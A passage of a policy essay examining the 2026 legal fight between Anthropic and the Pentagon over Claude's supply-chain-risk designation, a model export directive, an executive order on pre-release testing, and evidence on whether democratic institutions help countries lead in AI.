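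In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the military.

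After such a disagreement, a buyer would normally go elsewhere, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth instead gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

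Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

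Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter the next day, but wrote in its appeal brief that one of the written determinations arrived on 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The older law, which Lin considered in California, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued and ruled against them on 27 August.

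Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The whole official rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installation. Lin concluded that the company could readily have corrected this misunderstanding if officials had asked. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a new contract. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

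The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

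On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot use an old version forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

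The majority treated the lack of advance notice as harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had rejected the reply on 3 June. This was a weak hearing because the reply went to the official who had already said publicly, "This decision is final."

The claim of urgency is also open to doubt. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so two weeks' notice would have added about 8% to that time. Officials could answer that replacing a model takes months however dangerous it is. In August, though, the same appeals court had ruled on the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Lin cites that ruling for the principle that officials must first share their unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing, unless they show a particular need for haste.

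Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Anthropic's case, thought the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Supporters of the Pentagon think this gives too little weight to soldiers' needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the president-aligned America First Policy Institute, agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he objects that commanders can't be sure what their software will do if a supplier controls its lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop a boot-maker from using Claude.

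The case has divided people along different lines than the debate over AI rules. The Cato Institute, which favors light regulation, and the American Civil Liberties Union both backed Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google.

Both rulings may face further review. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). That case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings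 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but cannot enforce the wider boycott.

### Contracts and revenue

The clearest effects were on contracts. Federal agencies began ending their use of Claude within hours of the president's order. One business partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the dispute, and some investors raised similar ones.

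Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company made this estimate for a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a twentieth or less of that loss. Most of the threatened loss would therefore have come from the boycott, which would have made other companies choose between Anthropic and the military.

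The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had since risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already blocked the boycott. But the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could do well without most defence work. It is weak evidence of how the boycott would have affected Anthropic, or a start-up with one product and no money for two lawsuits.

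There is less evidence about other companies. Trade groups told Lin's court that members had lost contracts and faced a "compliance crisis". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling creates uncertainty for any technology company that sells to the military. CCIA represents such companies and supported Anthropic in court, and it does not measure lost investment. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the boycott, so the threat did not drive every frontier developer away. A rival may even benefit from such a threat, at least until officials threaten it too.

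### The Mythos export directive

The government also used its export powers against Anthropic. Just Security reports that the administration considered the company's Mythos model too dangerous in the wrong hands and ordered Anthropic to block foreign users from it.

Anthropic announced in April that it would make Mythos available for defending computer systems, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. She thought this cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It is easier to reconcile with the export directive, since a government can trust a model enough to use it and still fear what an enemy would do with it.

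The case for acting quickly is also stronger for Mythos than for the contract dispute. If a hostile government used the model to break into a power grid, a later court ruling would not undo the damage. Foreign users would have had access to the model throughout a public consultation lasting months.

Other developers can learn little from an order to a single company about which of their models might be banned next. A German hospital that builds its records system on an American model could lose access without warning, and that risk weakens Nguyen's argument that American institutions will attract foreign buyers. Officials could act first and then, within 30 days, publish the level of ability that triggers a ban and let the company challenge it before a judge with security clearance.

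### Executive Order 14409

A similar argument over speed preceded Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing new models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew a draft on 21 May after President Trump raised concerns that it would hinder American companies against Chinese ones. The draft reportedly asked developers for up to 90 days' access before release, and the version he signed on 2 June asked for up to 30. The difference matters because the American lead is only a few months, though a developer can shorten the delay by running its own tests at the same time as the government's.

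The order gave agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for identifying "covered frontier models", and gave the NSA the final say over which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The 30-day period comes before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. The order rules out compulsory licensing but does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part.

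Because the framework was still secret in mid-October, outsiders could not check how long reviews took or whether any developer had refused one. In June, Arnold & Porter had also considered it unresolved what legal protection developers would have for the information they shared.

On paper, this is less restrictive than a compulsory rule. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers also cannot train a model to score just below a threshold they do not know, and officials can update the tests as quickly as models improve.

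But a developer that has watched the Anthropic dispute may not feel free to refuse. Suppose a 30-day wait would cost it $50 million in sales, and it sees a 5% chance that officials would punish a refusal in ways that cost it $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so it waits. A law with a maximum fine of $1 million would put less pressure on it. The developer also has less protection than it would under a law, because it cannot appeal a request it was formally free to decline.

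Uncertainty about which models are covered can lengthen the wait. If a developer releases four models a year and a published rule covers one, it waits 30 days in total. If it cannot tell which one is covered and submits all four, it could wait 120 days. A quick, reliable answer from the NSA would avoid most of the extra delay. The voluntary scheme probably is less burdensome for a developer that sells nothing to the government and has little to fear from it.

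The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have, and how a company can challenge the decision. Publishing this would do little harm to security, since none of it would help an attacker.

### What would show that discretion deters investment

Government discretion is more likely to deter start-ups from entering the market than to reduce investment in frontier developers, so the enormous sums that American frontier developers have raised do not show that it is harmless. Suppose investors expect $1 billion put into a frontier developer to return $3 billion. A 10% chance of losing everything lowers the expected return to $2.7 billion, and they still invest. With the same risk, a start-up that must spend $10 million to earn $11 million would expect only $9.9 million, and would not enter. Researchers should therefore look for the effects of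 discretion among smaller firms.

The Anthropic litigation is an unusually good test because the decisions went in opposite directions. The president and Hegseth acted on 27 February, Lin blocked their actions on 26 March, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the Washington court ruled against it on 25 September. Researchers could compare listed software companies that depend on defence contracts with similar ones that do not, leaving out Anthropic's direct rivals. If the defence suppliers' shares fell relative to the others' after decisions for the government and rose relative to them after decisions for Anthropic, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to anything else.

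Researchers would also need evidence of what companies did, such as how many bid for AI contracts. If the average defence contract attracted six bidders before the dispute and four afterwards, while similar state government contracts went from six to 5.5, the dispute may have reduced the number of bidders by 1.5 per Pentagon contract. Researchers could then interview companies that stopped bidding to find out whether they feared a designation or disliked the "all lawful uses" clause, which would put off some suppliers even if every official followed published rules.

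## Whether democracies have an advantage in AI

American courts have put some limits on how the government may treat an AI company. Chinese companies have no comparable protection from their government, yet their models are only months behind the best American ones. This counts against the view that open institutions help a country innovate.

Democracies are richer on average than autocracies and produce more patents, but they also differ in schooling, history and much else. Economists have therefore studied what happens when a country changes from one system to the other.

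### Democracy and economic growth

The best-known study, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and identified 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because dictatorships often fall during recessions, and the economy may then recover for reasons unrelated to the country's politics.

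The economists dealt with this by comparing new democracies with countries that had similar recent economic histories but remained autocratic. They also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves. When several neighbours become democracies, a country is more likely to follow for reasons that have little to do with its own economy. With each method, they estimated that income per person was about 20% to 25% higher after 25 years than it would otherwise have been.

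A gain of 20% over 25 years adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth each year:

1.2<sup>1/25</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.7%

The income gain from democracy also comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) points out that the gain explains little of the gap between rich democracies and poor autocracies. The average autocracy in the data had an income of $2,074 per person, and the average democracy had $8,149. Raising the autocracy's income by 20% would close only about 7% of that gap.

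The result most relevant to AI is that the economists found no detectable effect of democracy on total factor productivity, a rough measure of technology based on the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. New democracies enrolled more children in school, reduced child mortality and reformed their economies. Those are good reasons to want democracy, but they do not show that it leads to better inventions. The study also groups together elections, checks on the executive and broad political participation, so it cannot show what each contributes.

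### Democracy and patents

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that open debate and freedom from central control help knowledge grow. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang et al., 2017) tested this idea with patents from 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. Its difference-in-differences comparison found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their citations by later patents, or their originality.

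Later studies are more favourable to Popper. *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, used patent and trademark applications from 132 countries between 1980 and 2017, and other researchers cite it as evidence that democracy promotes innovation. *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, by Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), found an indirect effect in 121 countries. The effect works mainly through the free flow of information, meaning that people can easily look things up and say what they think. Market-friendly laws mattered less. A country can have such laws without a free flow of information. Singapore, for example, has some of the world's most market-friendly institutions and considerable censorship.

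An indirect benefit should still have raised patenting in the countries that Gao and colleagues studied, unless something offset it. Yoon and colleagues suggest that one reason it might not have is that governments moving towards democracy often adopt market reforms without lifting censorship, so their inventors miss the main benefit.

Research on universities points the same way. *Academic Freedom May Lead to Economic Growth through Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) found that, in data on 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, countries with more academic freedom filed more patents, and later inventors cited those patents more often. This is a correlation, and a country that grows rich may come to have both freer universities and more inventors.

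Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, where companies keep many of their best methods secret and release others for anyone to use. The freedom to read and criticise is different from a legal duty to publish safety tests. These studies give some support to the case for a free press and independent universities, but they provide very little evidence about a law like California's SB 53.

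### Police contracts and facial recognition in China

Autocrats have reason to fear innovation because new technology can create rivals with money and influence, and inventors have reason to worry that autocrats will seize what they build. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether AI might be an exception because it helps a government watch its people.

Economists combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. After local unrest, police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition, with most of the increase in the following quarter. The results were similar when the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest, to separate the effect of unrest from other things that might raise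 spending at the same time, such as fast economic growth.

The purchases seem to have helped prevent unrest. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less of it in places where security agencies had already bought more of this AI.

The suppliers then became more innovative. Within two years of winning its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these additional products were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Companies without contracts had no detectable losses, so the suppliers probably did not gain by harming their rivals.

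Security contracts give a company revenue and access to a great deal of data. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province asked for a system covering at least 30 million people. Companies with contracts from security agencies in calmer places also produced more commercial software, though the increase may have been smaller, so the effect did not depend on political repression. A democracy can also be a large and demanding customer, and Beraja and colleagues compare China's purchases with the American military research that led to the internet. But a democracy that limits what police may do with photographs of people's faces gives up some of the data, so in this case protecting people's rights probably reduces innovation.

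The study is strong evidence that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other in one industry, but weaker evidence about frontier AI. The economists describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and do not claim that China's success in AI comes mainly from repression. Chatbots also differ from face scanners because they produce text, which a government that censors speech has reason to fear.

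### China's rules for AI

Companies in China must follow several sets of binding AI rules. Since March 2022, those whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration and submit a self-assessment. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI with similar influence have had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the state. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. According to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, the government wants these rules to strengthen the party's control of information, make the country technologically self-sufficient and keep AI content in line with "socialist core values".

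These duties are heavier than any that an American state imposes on chatbots before release, and they have delayed products, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Yet Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier, which is good evidence that binding AI rules don't inevitably leave a country far behind.

The rules may still have slowed Chinese companies, which might have been even closer to American companies without them. If a company must wait a month for approval before releasing a model, that month of its lag comes from the review, not from slower research. Following is also easier than leading, because a follower can see which methods worked.

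The 2023 rules also leave a company free to develop and use generative AI that it does not offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train its next model while officials assess the last one. A rule requiring permission before training would be a much harder test of whether regulation slows research, and China's experience provides little evidence about the effects of such a rule.

China's experience provides even less evidence about accountability. The state has access to the full algorithm registry, but the public can see only part of it. Officials hold companies responsible for their chatbots' output, but companies have little recourse when officials make a bad decision. In *Prygodicz*, by contrast, a court approved compensation from the Australian government for people the government had wronged. China's labelling rule is an exception because, like the EU's disclosure duty, it gives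 information to ordinary users.

Writing a government's powers into published laws does not make their use predictable, because officials can still decide case by case. Perry World House's *Engineering Competition* describes how China's laws on economic retaliation give officials formal authority but leave them wide political discretion in using it.

Political control can hold AI back. A company that fears punishment for a chatbot's answer about politics has reason to spend time on censorship instead of making the model more useful. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public life for months after angering the Chinese Communist Party, which may have made other founders more cautious. Despite both problems, Chinese developers are not far from the frontier.

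Wu thinks "democracy versus autocracy" is a misleading description of the rivalry between the United States and China. In both countries, technology companies help to write and enforce the rules, and local governments matter more than most accounts suggest. American states pass most of their country's AI laws, while Chinese local governments try out policies that the national government may later adopt. On this view, comparing only the two national governments misses much of what shapes the companies' behaviour.

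### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers can measure a country's lead by how long another country takes to match it. If an American model reaches a certain score in April and a Chinese model first reaches it in November, China is seven months behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The mid-2026 assessments cited by Prabhakar and colleagues put the gap at three to eight months.

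Other comparisons also suggest a small American lead. *The ATOM Report* (2026) shows that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 and stayed ahead through January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open models in 2026 have been about four months behind the best closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how far China is from the frontier. In July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index within a day, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

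Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). That sounds smaller, but it measures a difference in scores rather than time. If models improve by 1% a month on some test, a 2.7% gap takes almost three months to close, and if they have nearly reached the maximum score, it could take much longer. All these estimates compare released models, so they miss any that companies in either country have kept private.

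The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in ability. Abiri put American AI computing capacity at about ten times China's in early 2025. Estimates for individual models differ even more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels that figure speculative. Four months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145 on Epoch's scale to Grok 4's 147, after training with about 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations:

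(5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) ÷ (4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>) ≈ 119

Chinese developers have come close to American ones with far less computation. Grok 4 is an extreme case, but OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150, used roughly 16 times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking.

### What a 30-day delay would cost

Suppose a law made every American developer wait 30 days before releasing a model, about the longest review under the voluntary federal scheme, and that Chinese developers did not wait. The share of the lead it would use up depends on which estimate is right:

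| Estimate of the American lead | Months | Share used by a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, longest gap since 2023 | 14 | 7% |
| Prabhakar and colleagues, upper end | 8 | 12% |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | 14% |
| Epoch AI, shortest gap since 2023 | 4 | 25% |
| Prabhakar and colleagues, lower end | 3 | 33% |

Losing a seventh of the lead is a real setback, and losing a third is a large one. But the lead would shrink only once, because the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. If a company finishes one model in January and the next in May, customers get each one 30 days later, in February and June.

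The company's researchers could use the January model to write code and run experiments from the day they finished training it, and the computers that trained it could start on the next one.

The lead might shrink by less than 30 days, because Chinese developers learn from American models by studying their answers, and releasing a model a month later also makes them wait a month to study it. If they could make no progress without copying, the delay would leave the lead unchanged. They clearly can make some, so the lead would probably shrink by somewhere between zero and 30 days.

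Some delays to release would slow research. A company that waits a month to release a model loses a month of extra sales, which could have paid for computing power, and a month of learning how customers use the model. Its safety researchers may spend the wait answering officials' questions. A rule that also stopped the company from using the model internally would slow research most. If all research stopped during each wait, the company would lose another month with every generation, and a seven-month lead would be gone after seven generations. Whether a law covers internal use therefore matters more than whether the wait is 20 days or 30.

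### Capital, chips, talent and market size

The United States may lead in AI because of its institutions, but it also has more money, better chips and more of the world's best researchers. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In 2024, it was almost 12 times China's. That ratio exaggerates the difference because much of China's spending goes through state investment funds that the private figures leave out, as *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) notes.

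Chips are probably the clearest American advantage over China. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies adapted to the restrictions. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026)). Chinese models might have caught up with American ones altogether if their developers could have bought any chip they wanted, so the small remaining gap in ability does not prove that the controls failed.

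In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) build on the usual explanation that countries fight over chips because they fear one another, adding that constitutional powers, legal systems and relations between government and industry make some strategies easier than others. They expect the United States to keep favouring export controls, which the executive can lead, over large-scale industrial policy, and China to rely on state-led investment. They expect the EU to keep relying largely on its national governments while it tries to build a common strategy. The EU nevertheless has great leverage through ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

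Bradford and colleagues do not conclude that any one of the three systems is better. They are cautiously optimistic that the rivalry will not escalate without limit, because domestic politics and commercial interests restrain all three. Their account also complicates the case for open institutions, because the United States' most direct tool for slowing China depends on executive power. Officials can use it quickly partly because they do not have to consult everyone it affects.

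Talent fits the institutional explanation better. Most of the top AI researchers at American institutions came from abroad. Many presumably came for the pay and the computing power, but academic freedom and the chance to start a company also attract researchers, and both depend on a country's institutions. A government could lose that advantage through its visa policy, even if its AI laws stayed the same.

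Market size explains little of the gap between the United States and China, which has more people. It better explains why neither Canada nor Sweden has a frontier developer of its own.

These explanations also overlap. Suppose American courts and contract law attract half the capital that AI companies raise. A researcher who compared countries with equal capital would wrongly conclude that courts made no difference, because the comparison would remove their main effect. If the researcher ignored capital, the courts would get credit for the effect of all of it, including the half they did not attract.

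Democratic institutions should not get too much credit for success in AI, since democracy has not been enough to put a country near the frontier and China got there without it. Britain, Canada and Japan have elections, independent courts and free universities, but none of them rivals the United States or China. In a sample of 164 frontier models from 2025, Chinese organisations had released 79, American organisations 68, and those in all other countries combined 17 (*Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026)). The sample includes many models that were not the best of their time, so it is better evidence of which countries take part than of which ones lead.

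### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the race to build the best model gets too much attention. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), he argues in a 2024 book that the rise of great powers depends more on how widely they use a technology with many applications, such as electricity, than on dominating a few new industries before anyone else, which is how many historians explain their rise.

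A country with older AI can gain more than the country with the best AI if it uses AI more widely. Suppose one country has the best AI, which raises productivity by 10% wherever people use it, but only 30% of its economy uses it. Its overall gain is 3%. Another country has older AI that raises productivity by 8%, but 60% of its economy uses it, so its overall gain is 4.8%.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate that China had a "diffusion deficit". He separated an international innovation index into measures of inventing new technology and measures of spreading it. China's average world ranking was 13.8 for invention, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading technology, against 26.9 for the United States. More than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than twice the Chinese rate. By his count, 159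 American universities employed someone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China.

Those figures are from 2021 or earlier, and AI has spread faster than cloud computing did. The KPMG survey found that AI use at work was more common in China than in most Western countries. Chinese companies may still be slow to put AI into factories and business software, even if they adopted chatbots quickly.

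Ding also told the Senate that American regulation would not let China race ahead. He and two co-authors had written that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. That is no longer true, but his argument about diffusion still supports his conclusion, because a 30-day wait does a country little harm if most of its businesses take years to adopt a new technology.

He recommends more AI training in community colleges, centres that help small businesses use the technology, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress expert advice. These measures have little to do with transparency or due process. Independent testing could also help if it persuaded hospitals and banks to buy AI systems, but it would not help a factory owner who cannot find anyone to install the software.

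Ding limits the argument to economic growth. He accepts that being first may matter more for military power. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software a few months early could be very valuable even if almost nobody else uses it.
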